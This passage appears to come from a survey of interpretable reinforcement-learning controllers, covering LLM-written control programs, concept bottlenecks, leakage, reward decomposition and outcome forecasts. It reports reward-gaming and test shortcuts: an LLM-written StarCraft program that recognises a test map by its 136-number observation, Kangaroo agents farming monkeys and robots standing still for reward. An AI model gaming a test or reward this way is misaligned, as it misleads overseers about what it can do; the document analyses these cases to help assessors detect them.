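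Revision often makes a program worse. Across 360 games on six Atari titles, 72% of the programs scored below the best one already found in the same run. All of them ran without crashing, so the only way to detect a bad revision was to run it in the game and check its score.

Other researchers vary what the language model receives. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, keep a pool of programs and give the model pictures of each one's behaviour, showing, for example, where a car left the road. On a car-racing game, this raised the average score on test tracks from 79 to 96 out of 100. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, supply hints about the task and statistics on how each program failed. Their method earned an average reward of 67 on a moon-landing task, while two methods without such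 feedback earned less than 10 with the same number of requests to the language model.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, let a coding agent read the simulator's source code. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, needed 1,789 simulated steps to write a program that finds a key and opens a door, while the best neural method needed 400,000. On 8 of 16 tasks, the agent did as well or better without the source code.

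Learning from the code can also put assumptions into the controller. In a task with four connected rooms, the agent learned from the code that each inner wall has exactly one opening. Its program therefore treats the rest of a wall as solid once it finds a door, and takes 28 moves on average instead of 34. The assumption would be wrong in a building with two doors in one wall, but an assessor could find it by reading the program.

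### How the programs compare with networks

The programs beat neural controllers on some tasks and lose badly on others:

| Task | Program | Neural controller | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, test tracks (out of 100) | 96.4 | 94.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9 (wins) | 100% | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 (wins) | 85% | 95% | Zhang and colleagues |
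| Moon landing (average reward) | 144 | 214 | Guo and colleagues |
| Walking and running robots (normalised score) | 59.9 | 80.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Robot hand (normalised score) | 17.4 | 34.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

In the last two rows, the program and the network both had to learn from recordings, with no trials of their own. Even so, programs fairly consistently do well when a task breaks down into cases a person could describe, and worse when it requires many joints to move together smoothly.

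Guo and colleagues emphasise that their 59-line program succeeded in 70% of moon landings and the network in 60%, where success means a reward of at least 200. If those rates come from the ten landings used to score each program, the difference is only one landing. Successful landings contribute at least 140 points (0.7 × 200) to the program's average reward of 143.6, so the failed 30% must average 12 points or less. An assessor would care more about those failures than about the success rate.

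For robots with many joints, Ahmed and colleagues have the language model write 14 terms, such as forward speed or the tilt of the body, and use a random search to find how strongly each term should drive each motor. With the resulting controller, HalfCheetah, which has six motors, travelled 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On other robots, the method mostly found ways to stand still. Their tasks reward every step that the robot stays upright, and writing the controller as code does not correct a badly chosen reward. The Hopper controller moved 1.5 metres in 1,000 steps and the Humanoid ended up slightly behind its starting point, yet both collected substantial reward.

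Programs can also be brittle. Zhang and colleagues took programs that solved four navigation tasks every time and shrank the field of view from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5. Success fell to 1% or less on all four tasks. The agent repaired the programs in one revision, without any new trials, and they again succeeded at least 98% of the time. In the battle of marines, shorter sight cut the win rate from 85% to 4%, and it fell to 2% after the same kind of repair.

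### Choosing and checking candidates

A search produces dozens of programs, and somebody has to decide which to use. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, studied this choice for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A language model drafts three strategies in words, picks one, writes the code for it, and receives a detailed score for each of eight simulated jobs.

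The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple one written by hand, but only one of 52 searches found it. Half of the searches had found their best program by the fourth round, so Siboni and colleagues recommend running several searches of 10 to 20 rounds rather than one long one. They also suggest keeping about four programs with different strengths, simulating all of them on each new job and using whichever does best. This suits a steel mill, which knows the job in advance, better than it would suit the hospital cart. Nobody can simulate the next hour of a corridor, and the assessor would also have to read four programs.

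Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 programs automatically, typically in 0.05 seconds each. Z3 proved three safety properties for every program: it never outputs a reduction past the target thickness, above the permitted limit or below zero. Random tests covered the properties Z3 could not handle.

The best program passed all three proofs and still failed on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The program finishes in a single pass if the remainder is within the largest permitted reduction, which was 3.4 mm. The remainder exceeded that limit by 15 millionths of a millimetre, so the program output a reduction of about 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed as it was and the program repeated the same output until time ran out. The audit had no rule requiring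 the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one extra line would have caught the fault.

Another gap in the proofs is that they cover only what the program requests, while the mill's limits apply to the resulting force and torque. On 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded those limits 13 times and the handwritten one 4 times. Similarly, a proof that the hospital cart's program never commands more than walking pace near a person would not rule out the cart rolling faster down a ramp.

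An early version of the checking software gave invalid proofs that 63 programs remove more from thicker slabs, because it had failed to translate part of the code and was analyzing a constant. After the researchers fixed this, the software could not prove the property for any of the 174 programs, and random tests found 13 that violated it.

### Measuring readability without readers

Most of these papers call their controllers readable simply because they are programs. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure readability in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. Studies with people are expensive, so they used substitutes that a computer can calculate. They took "simulatable" to mean either that a person can work out the controller's action in a given state or that a person can read the whole controller. They measure the first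 by how long a computer takes to choose one action, and the second by the program's size in bytes.

These numbers are little use for comparing controllers if one calls a fast library and another does not. The researchers therefore "unfold" every controller into plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out in sequence. A simple controller for a car in a valley, for example, unfolds into three weighted sums, one per action, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, small and large controllers of the same type had almost the same measurements, which contradicts earlier studies with people.

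Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 controllers of four types: weighted sums, ordinary trees, trees with oblique tests, and very small neural networks. The types ranked differently on speed and size. Trees choose an action quickly because they follow one path, but a large tree takes up more space than a compact network, so the network can be easier to read in full. No type gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small network was best on the moon-landing task, and a tree was best on Pong. None of the controllers reached the required score on Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the state.

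The measures broadly agree with earlier user studies, which is some reason to trust them for comparing controllers. But they count operations and ignore meaning, so a program whose inputs have names like "distance to nearest person" gets the same score as one whose inputs are called "feature 13" and "feature 7".

### When a program is too long to inspect

No one has established how long a program can be before it stops being readable, and the examples suggest that the number of lines is a poor guide. Guo and colleagues' 59-line program splits the descent into three phases by altitude, and an engineer can check each phase separately. A single line can be harder to understand. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a program for scheduling factory jobs picks one of its rules if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST is greater than zero. The signs show whether each quantity raises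 or lowers the total, but nobody can tell at a glance which combinations make it positive.

Some controllers are short programs whose code reveals little about how they behave, because their behavior depends on fitted weights or recorded data. Ahmed and colleagues' HalfCheetah controller is a page of clear definitions plus 84 fitted weights (14 terms for each of six motors), and the weights determine what the robot does. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent 10 recorded runs of the same robot, and it wrote a program that chooses actions by comparing the current state with recorded ones. A reader might have to make 10,000 comparisons to check one action by hand.

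Inspection is most useful for finding conditions that should not be there. One of Zhang and colleagues' StarCraft programs applies its main tactics only if the observation contains exactly 136 numbers, which is how it recognises a particular test map. Someone reading the program can find this shortcut by asking what the 136 is for, but could not detect it from any score on that map.

Comments are less reliable than code. A comment in the published Pong program refers to the ball's position in roughly ten steps, but the code uses five. In the best steel-rolling program, a comment describes a cautious branch that splits the last reduction into two passes, but that branch can never run because an earlier line always catches the same cases. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students in computer science to review their programs, and the students reported that they understood the code and found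 the comments especially helpful. A stricter test would have removed the comments and asked the students to predict what the program would do, since people often misread formal rules they believe they understand.

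## Making decisions pass through named concepts

A tree or a program is only as readable as its inputs, and a concept bottleneck is meant to keep those inputs readable. It is a layer of human-named quantities through which every decision must pass. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) studied the idea for networks that classify images. One network, g, turns an image x into concepts c, and another, f, turns the concepts into an answer y:

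c = g(x), y = f(c)

For the hospital cart, c might contain "the lamp over bed 3 is lit" and "distance to the nearest person", and y would be the next movement. Since f receives nothing but c, daylight can affect the cart's route only by changing a value in c.

People usually have to label example images with the correct concept values. For controllers that learn from reward, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains both parts together by minimising L_RL + λ × L_C, where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and λ sets the weight of L_C. *LICORICE* (2024) reduces the labelling work by choosing which examples people label and by training the concept layers and the decision layers in turn.

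### From images to objects, relations and actions

Most classifiers need only properties of single objects, such as a bird's wing colour. A controller also needs relations between objects, such as how far away a trolley is and whether it is getting closer. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore chain several bottlenecks together. They call their controllers SCoBots, and each decision follows this path:

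s → Ω → Γ → a

1. An object extractor, ω, turns the last few video frames, s, into a list of objects, Ω. The list gives each object's type, size, colour, and current and previous positions.
2. A relation extractor, μ, applies fixed formulas to the objects to get the relations, Γ. The formulas include the horizontal distance between two objects and the speed of one. People choose the formulas and can remove any of them.
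3. An action selector, ρ, turns the relations into an action, a. The researchers train it as a small neural network and then use VIPER to distil it into a decision tree.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right in one situation because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. A tree with ordinary tests cannot subtract one position from another, so μ has to supply the distances. When the researchers left out the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the neural action selectors did noticeably worse on only one.

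Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, with three training runs per game. Like Kohler and colleagues, they took near-perfect object data from the game's memory, so the results give little evidence of how the method works with a camera.

The SCoBots generally scored about as well as, or better than, neural networks that learned from the images. But the comparison may depend on the version of the game. On Kangaroo, the image-based network scored 790 in the version used for the comparison and 13,297 in an older one, where actions do not randomly repeat.

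### The opponent's paddle in Pong

When Delfosse and colleagues read their Pong tree, they found the same shortcut that Kohler and colleagues edited out of theirs. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

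Attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced an action, had not revealed this problem. For the image-based networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a competent player.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the image-based networks dropped to the level of random play. The unfamiliar sight of a screen without an opponent might by itself impair a network that works from images, so the researchers also used the version with a visible but motionless opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance.

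The readable tree showed which cue to vary, and varying it revealed the same weakness in networks that nobody could read. A readable controller may therefore be worth training even if a different one will be deployed, although the two may not learn the same shortcut.

The researchers repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the controllers. The new controllers could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and they averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, up from 17.2. Deleting a concept works only if the controller can do without it. The hospital could remove daylight from the cart's concepts but would have to keep people, even if the cart had learned to use nurses as a cue for where meals should go.

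A controller can still learn a shortcut when its inputs have names. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that the ball and the paddle remain correlated after a program turns them into named objects, and proposes learning which objects cause which events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) found that blacking out everything except the objects can reduce reliance on the opponent's paddle, without a full set of named concepts. This masking makes the controller more robust, but an assessor still can't read the controller's rule.

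Blüml and colleagues tested how far the problem extends by simplifying 15 Atari games. In one, the player must cross a road where all the cars have stopped. People did better on 13 of the simplified games than on the originals. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the games, and lost less overall than the other controllers tested. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance for all the object-based controllers.

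### When the reward teaches the wrong goal

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who, according to the game's documentation, is trying to reach her captive joey on the top floor. Monkeys attack her on the way, and punching them earns more points in total than climbing to the joey. The SCoBots learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

This differs from goal misgeneralisation, because the controllers were pursuing exactly what they were rewarded for. Measuring their reward would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to compare their behaviour with what the designers wanted.

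Delfosse and colleagues used the named positions to write an additional reward for moving along each floor in the right direction and for climbing. The SCoBots retrained with this reward completed the level every time. The original SCoBots and the image-based networks, which were trained without it, did not complete the level. The experiment shows that named concepts make such a correction easy to write, but an image-based network might also have learned from the additional reward.

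A correction can also introduce a new fault. In the skiing game, the researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the controller learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed as well.

### Concepts on a real robot arm

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real robot arm with a camera. Its controller chooses among ready-made skills, such as "open the microwave" or "pour", and a separate neural controller moves the arm's joints to carry out each one.

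For each of four household tasks, a language model proposes yes-or-no concepts that can be checked in camera images, such as "bread inside microwave". The researchers remove any that are ambiguous, irrelevant or redundant, leaving 11 to 21 per task. A vision-language model then labels the training images with the concepts.

A standard image network, which the researchers leave unchanged, turns each picture into 512 numbers. The concept layer combines these into one score z per concept and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

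concept value = σ(p × z + q)

The function σ maps any number into that range, and p and q are constants learned for each concept. A decision tree up to seven levels deep then chooses the skill from the concept values at the current and previous steps. The controller does not need the language and vision-language models after training.

Wen and colleagues measure how much of the correct sequence of skills a controller selects before its first mistake. They compare ConceptTree with a classifier that applies weighted sums to the same concepts, and with a vision-language model that chooses skills directly:

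| Task | ConceptTree | Weighted sums | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% |
| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Serving cola | 95% | 87% | 20% |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% |

These figures measure the choice of skill, not how often the arm spilled the coffee. The tree's explanations are short, averaging three to six tests per decision.

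In one failure, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree chose correctly. Comparing the path the tree took with the nearest path that leads to the right skill shows which concept to change. This requires knowing the right skill, so the method is better suited to investigating a failure than to predicting one.

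### Choosing the concepts

A bottleneck can use only the concepts someone has given it. SCoBots describe objects well, but Delfosse and colleagues note that the game MsPacman also requires a description of the maze. If the cart has no concept for a wet floor, it cannot slow down for one, however good its decision tree is.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of the choice. They start with a long list of candidate concepts and look for a small set that separates situations in which the same action has very different consequences. For a set of concepts g, they define the error ε as:

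ε(g) = the largest value of |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)|

The comparison covers every action a and every pair of states s and s′ that have identical concept values. If the cart has no concept for a person ahead, an empty corridor and one with a nurse in it may give the action selector the same concept values. If carrying on has a Q-value of 10 in the first and 0 in the second, ε is then at least 10.

Raman and colleagues prove that the best controller using the chosen concepts falls short of the best possible controller by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With the cart's γ of 0.9, this is 200ε, so even an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of 20 points, twice the reward for a delivery. The limit is therefore more useful for choosing between sets of concepts than for showing that a set is safe.

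With perfect concept values, the method beat simpler ways of choosing concepts on four of five tasks, but it did poorly on Pong. Nothing in the method discourages shortcuts, either. In ordinary Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle separates situations almost as well as the height of the ball, and both are candidate concepts. A person still has to decide which one the controller should be allowed to use.

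Another approach is to let the network form its own concepts. *Prism* (2026) does this for an agent that plays the board game Go, but the concepts have numbers instead of names. Replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever concept 16 was active reduced its win rate from 100% to 51.8%. The same test on concept 47, the most common concept and active about twice as often, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. An assessor would learn that concept 16 is important without knowing what it means. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) instead extracts readable concepts from driving networks after training. Changing the concepts linked to errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, but the networks' decisions don't have to pass through those concepts.

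### Errors in the concept detector

A controller with a camera still needs an opaque network to detect the concepts, and that network can learn shortcuts. In the cart's training ward, the detector for "lamp lit" could match every label by detecting daylight, and the tree would then appear to be following the lamp. The bottleneck makes this easier to test, because an assessor can show the detector pictures of lit and unlit lamps in bright and dark places without running the cart.

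Delfosse and colleagues tested whether their controllers could learn from imperfect object data. They made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The controllers learned about as well as they did without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. However, these controllers used neural action selectors, not trees. A tree that changes its action at exactly 15 pixels could be more sensitive to a 3-pixel error.

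Raman and colleagues found that small differences in the accuracy of concept detectors can greatly affect a controller's performance. On cart-pole, with scores scaled from 0 to 100, a controller with three concepts scored 77 when its detectors were 95% accurate. With 85% accuracy, no controller they tried scored above 43, however many concepts it had. On Pong and a simulated insulin-dosing task, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal results. They also proved that an average accuracy close to 100% guarantees nothing in the worst case, because the few errors may make the two most different situations look the same.

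### Information that leaks through the bottleneck

A concept value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the cart's detector gives "lamp lit" a value of 0.99 for a lit lamp near the door and 0.91 for one near the window. A person would read both as "lit", but a tree with a threshold of 0.95 could use the difference to steer the cart towards daylight. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict that a person is male.

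Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's value carries more information about the correct answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the network's value for the concept, C is the true concept, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the network's value for one concept carries extra information about another.

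In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained networks to identify an object's shape through concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck still got the shape right 99.9% of the time. When they strictly limited the information each concept value could carry, accuracy fell to 24.9%. Most of the original accuracy must therefore have come from information that the concept names did not cover.

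Adding a penalty during training can reduce leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls every "yes" towards +3 and every "no" towards −3, which leaves little room for the value to vary with anything else. On photographs of birds, the strongest penalty reduced a measure of leaked information from 3.8% to 2.4%, but accuracy in naming the species fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Leakage also makes manual corrections less reliable. In the ordinary bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes led to more wrong answers.

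These experiments used image classifiers, so it is less clear how much controllers leak. SCoBots have some protection because fixed formulas compute the relations and the reward does not shape the object data. ConceptTree is more exposed because Wen and colleagues train its concept values both to match the labels and to help predict the right skill. When they raised the weight on skill prediction from 0 to 1, completion on the coffee task rose from 44% to 80% with the best tree depth for each setting. On the cola task it fell from 90% to 75%. The improvement on coffee could come from better concept detection, leakage or both.

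One partial remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the action selector receives it. In the cart, this would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.99, but it would not correct a detector that outputs "lit" whenever there is daylight.

An assessor could also try to measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes training one simple classifier on the network's concept values and another on the true ones. If the first does better, the network's values contain extra information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed a measure based on information theory. They tested it mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

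A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the least leakage scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. An assessor should therefore also change the concept values and check that the actions change as expected.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. The proposed training method repeatedly replaces the predicted concepts with their true values and penalises wrong answers, so the network learns to respond correctly to corrections while using extra information to fill the gaps. On a bird-naming task with only 22 concepts, a network with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with very little leakage. The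 network with unnamed values detected the named concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did, and gave most weight to nearly the same ones.

This is a good argument for a tool that helps an expert identify birds, but it is weaker for a controller that needs a safety assessment, because the 500 unnamed values could carry a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it. If a strict bottleneck performs badly, the designers have reason to look for a missing concept. If unnamed values compensate for that concept, the score stays high and the designers may not notice that it is missing.

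## Having the controller report what it expects to happen

A concept bottleneck shows what a controller has detected, but not which outcome makes it prefer one action to another. A controller's Q-values already forecast the total reward from each action, but very different futures can have the same total. Several methods therefore train the network to split its forecast by type of reward, by time or by event, or to show it as a picture.

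### Splitting the reward into named parts

Most rewards are sums of several parts, such as the hospital cart's points for deliveries and collisions. Ordinary training adds the parts up before the network receives them. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping them apart. The simulator outputs each part of the reward separately and the network learns one Q-value for each. The controller still takes the action with the highest total:

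Q(s,a) = Q_progress(s,a) + Q_collision(s,a) + Q_energy(s,a)

In the earlier junction example, the cart chose a clear corridor over a narrow passage that was one move shorter but carried a 5% risk of collision. Suppose its designers keep the same rewards and also deduct 2 points for the energy used in each move.

| Part | Narrow passage | Wide corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8.55 | 8.10 | +0.45 |
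| Collision | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Energy | −1.80 | −3.42 | +1.62 |
| Total | 5.85 | 4.68 | +1.17 |

With the energy charge, the cart takes the passage instead, which scores 1.17 points higher than the corridor. The last column shows that the cart accepts a risk of collision mainly to save energy, which the totals alone don't show. The corridor would score higher only if the designers deducted more than 46 points for a collision, instead of 20.

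Some rewards have ten or more parts, which makes the full comparison hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the example, the disadvantages total 0.90 and the energy saving alone exceeds that, so the short explanation is that the passage saves energy despite the collision risk.

### Learning the parts correctly

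A Q-value depends on what the controller will do next, so each part has to assume some next action. In an older method, the hybrid reward architecture, each part assumes the action that is best for that part alone. The parts can then predict outcomes that cannot all happen. In a small grid world, a controller trained this way stood next to a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the controller's Q-values for the other moves included reward from both the treasure and some gold elsewhere.

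Juozapaitis and colleagues instead calculate every part on the assumption that the controller takes the action with the highest total. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values for the best policy if the values are stored in a table and training keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover deep networks. In the grid world, where they could calculate the exact values, the learned parts came very close.

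Checking the prediction for each part of the reward can also reveal errors that don't show in the total. On a moon-landing task, the older method predicted large positive values for parts of the reward that can only be penalties. The researchers traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. An assessor can easily repeat this check, since a predicted sum of penalties should never be above zero.

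If a controller chooses actions by adding up its predictions for each part of the reward, those predictions determine its choice, even when some of them are wrong. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot that chooses actions this way from camera images. It uses a separate network for each part of the reward, which requires substantial extra computation, although Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the parts can share a network's early layers.

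Many other controllers use an actor-critic design, in which a critic predicts values during training and an actor chooses the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to these controllers. The critic's parts help train the actor but do not select its actions, so their predictions may not match the actor's choices.

### What the predictions reveal about goals

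The moon-landing reward gives 100 points for landing safely and deducts 100 for crashing. It also includes shaping rewards, which guide learning by giving extra points when the lander is upright, slow and close to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their successful controllers based nearly all their decisions on the shaping rewards, and that the crash penalty hardly mattered even near the ground.

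The missing crash penalty may indicate what the controller is pursuing. A controller that lands safely because it has learned to approach slowly may not avoid a crash that calls for a burst of speed. However, the penalty could be missing for a harmless reason. The comparison shows only differences between two actions, so the penalty would also drop out if both actions made a crash equally likely.

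A value prediction can expose a bad incentive even when it isn't split into components. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The agent earns points for achievements and loses a little whenever its health falls, but walking into lava ends the game without a penalty. Of 10,000 games, 69% ended in lava. Just beforehand, the agent was nearly always short of food, water or energy, and in 72% of cases the critic predicted that it would lose more points than it earned if it kept playing. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for death, the agent stopped ending games this way.

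Their method needs no change to training, because the critic already exists. They alter one thing in a state and see how the predicted value changes. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and the value was highest when both were present in 95.6% of the states tested. This suggests that the critic had learned the rule. An assessor could similarly add a person to the cart's path and check that the predicted value falls.

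### When the rewards will arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look similar. Step by step, they are very different:

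- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

For each action, the network has one output that predicts the reward at each of the next N steps and a final output for all later reward. Training compares the first output with the reward that arrives. It compares each of the others with the prediction the network makes for the same reward at the next step. Training only on the total does not work, because the individual outputs do not learn to represent the right steps.

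The outputs add up to the Q-value, so they determine the action just as the named parts do. To save time, Towers and colleagues used finished Atari controllers to help train new ones. The new controllers scored slightly higher on all three games tested, and training ran about 10% slower. But they are different networks, so their forecasts do not explain the original controllers. The hospital would have to install the new controller for its forecasts to be relevant.

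The forecasts are also short. Towers and colleagues predict 40 steps ahead, which is four seconds for a cart that makes ten decisions a second. They use a γ of 0.99, so if rewards arrived steadily, about two-thirds of the Q-value (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67) would fall in the final output, which doesn't show when rewards arrive. Having each output cover several steps extends the forecast but makes the timing less precise.

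Each output is also an average, so a guaranteed loss of 1 point gives the same output as a 5% chance of losing 20, although an assessor would treat them very differently.

### Which states and events lie ahead

Saulières finds that work on expected outcomes reports future states more often than rewards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep a record of the states that should follow each action, which they call a belief map. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it updates the map by the same rule, but adds a visit to a state instead of a reward. The map and the Q-value are then linked:

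Q(s,a) = Σ H(s′,a′) × R(s′,a′)

H(s′,a′) is the number of times the controller is expected to take action a′ in state s′ after starting with a in s, with later visits counting for less. The sum covers every state and action. Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. Neural networks start from random numbers, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

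The maps take up a lot of space. A taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions needs 3,000 Q-values, but storing a full map for each Q-value would take 9 million entries in total. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a few human concepts instead of every state.

They also prove that nobody can reliably work out the expected states from finished Q-values. If two corridors lead to the same bed for the same reward, the Q-value is the same whichever one the cart will use. An assessor could still run the finished cart in a simulator and watch where it goes, but the map can also show the experience behind the Q-values, which a simulation cannot. One blackjack controller learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed an exaggerated chance of going over 21, while a simulation would have used the true odds.

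*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate predictors for a finished controller. Each predictor gives the probability of a named event at each future step, which avoids the problem with averages. In the paper's test, a taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and it has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. The predictions showed that the taxi would head straight for the passenger with 10 units of fuel but would usually refuel first with 9. In another state, the controller chose a move that led to a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel six steps later.

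The game was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true probabilities. Average errors were tiny, but the largest error in the probability of running out of fuel was about 0.17 for actions the controller chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. The predictors start at zero, and most of their errors were underestimates, which are dangerous when the event is a collision. The controller doesn't use the predictors to choose actions, so they may disagree with the Q-values it does use. The predictors also need data on actions the controller would normally avoid, which a hospital could collect safely only in a simulator.

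### What the labels leave out

The parts can be no more informative than their labels. If the cart's designers label both brushing against a trolley and hitting a patient as "collision", the forecast will not show which one the controller expects. If no part of the reward covers blocking a fire exit, the forecast will not include it.

A label also tells the assessor what the points were for, but not which cue the network uses to predict them. A cart that follows daylight could predict high "progress" from going to the window bed when a different patient has called. The assessor would correctly read that the cart expects to make a delivery, but would have no hint that it is following daylight.

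*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward's code so that it returns named parts. This saves work, but someone has to check that the language model's names fit the parts. Forecasts without named parts may reveal little about goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people who saw 40-step reward forecasts identified the right goal out of four only 35% of the time.

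### Showing what would have had to differ

Some controllers learn a world model, a network that predicts the next scene from the current one and an action. These predictions do not depend on reward labels. The model can show what would probably happen if the cart took the corridor, but not why the cart didn't take it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model. A person names the action they wanted, and the ordinary world model predicts its result. The reverse model then generates a scene that could have come before that result. For instance, if a cart drives past a bed, the scene might show the bed a metre to the left, where it always stood in training. People who saw such scenes were better at identifying why an agent had failed.

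To train the reverse model, the researchers remove the rewards from a copy of the agent's recorded experience and play it backwards. In their experiment, the reverse model was a second network with 25 million parameters, as many as the ordinary world model. Training teaches the reverse model to reconstruct the earlier image but does not test whether the controller would choose the wanted action in that scene, so an assessor should give the generated scene to the controller and see which action it chooses.

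Comparing two imagined futures can also mislead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that both may look plausible but differ in hidden background factors. If a nurse steps out in the imagined passage but not in the imagined corridor, the comparison mixes the effect of the nurse with the effect of the route.

### Forecasts outside the training conditions

Large robot models can now output predicted camera images along with movements. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a two-armed robot whose controller outputs two seconds of movement, the camera images that should follow, and a value estimating how good the result will be. In its direct mode, the robot uses only the movements. In its planning mode, it proposes several movements, predicts the result of each and carries out the one with the highest value. Planning two seconds of movement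 this way takes about five seconds.

A controller trained to predict video may not need the predicted images to choose its movements. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to predict both video and movements, then skipped generating the video when the robot was running. It succeeded in 91.8% of simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two versions that generated the video. Success fell to 83.8% without video prediction during training, so learning to predict video helped. But a convincing video does not show that the controller relied on it.

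The result may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. *iWAM* (2026) reports that in new tasks and environments, Fast-WAM performs much worse than a version that generates the predicted future first. The prediction therefore seems to matter most in unfamiliar conditions, where it is least likely to be right.

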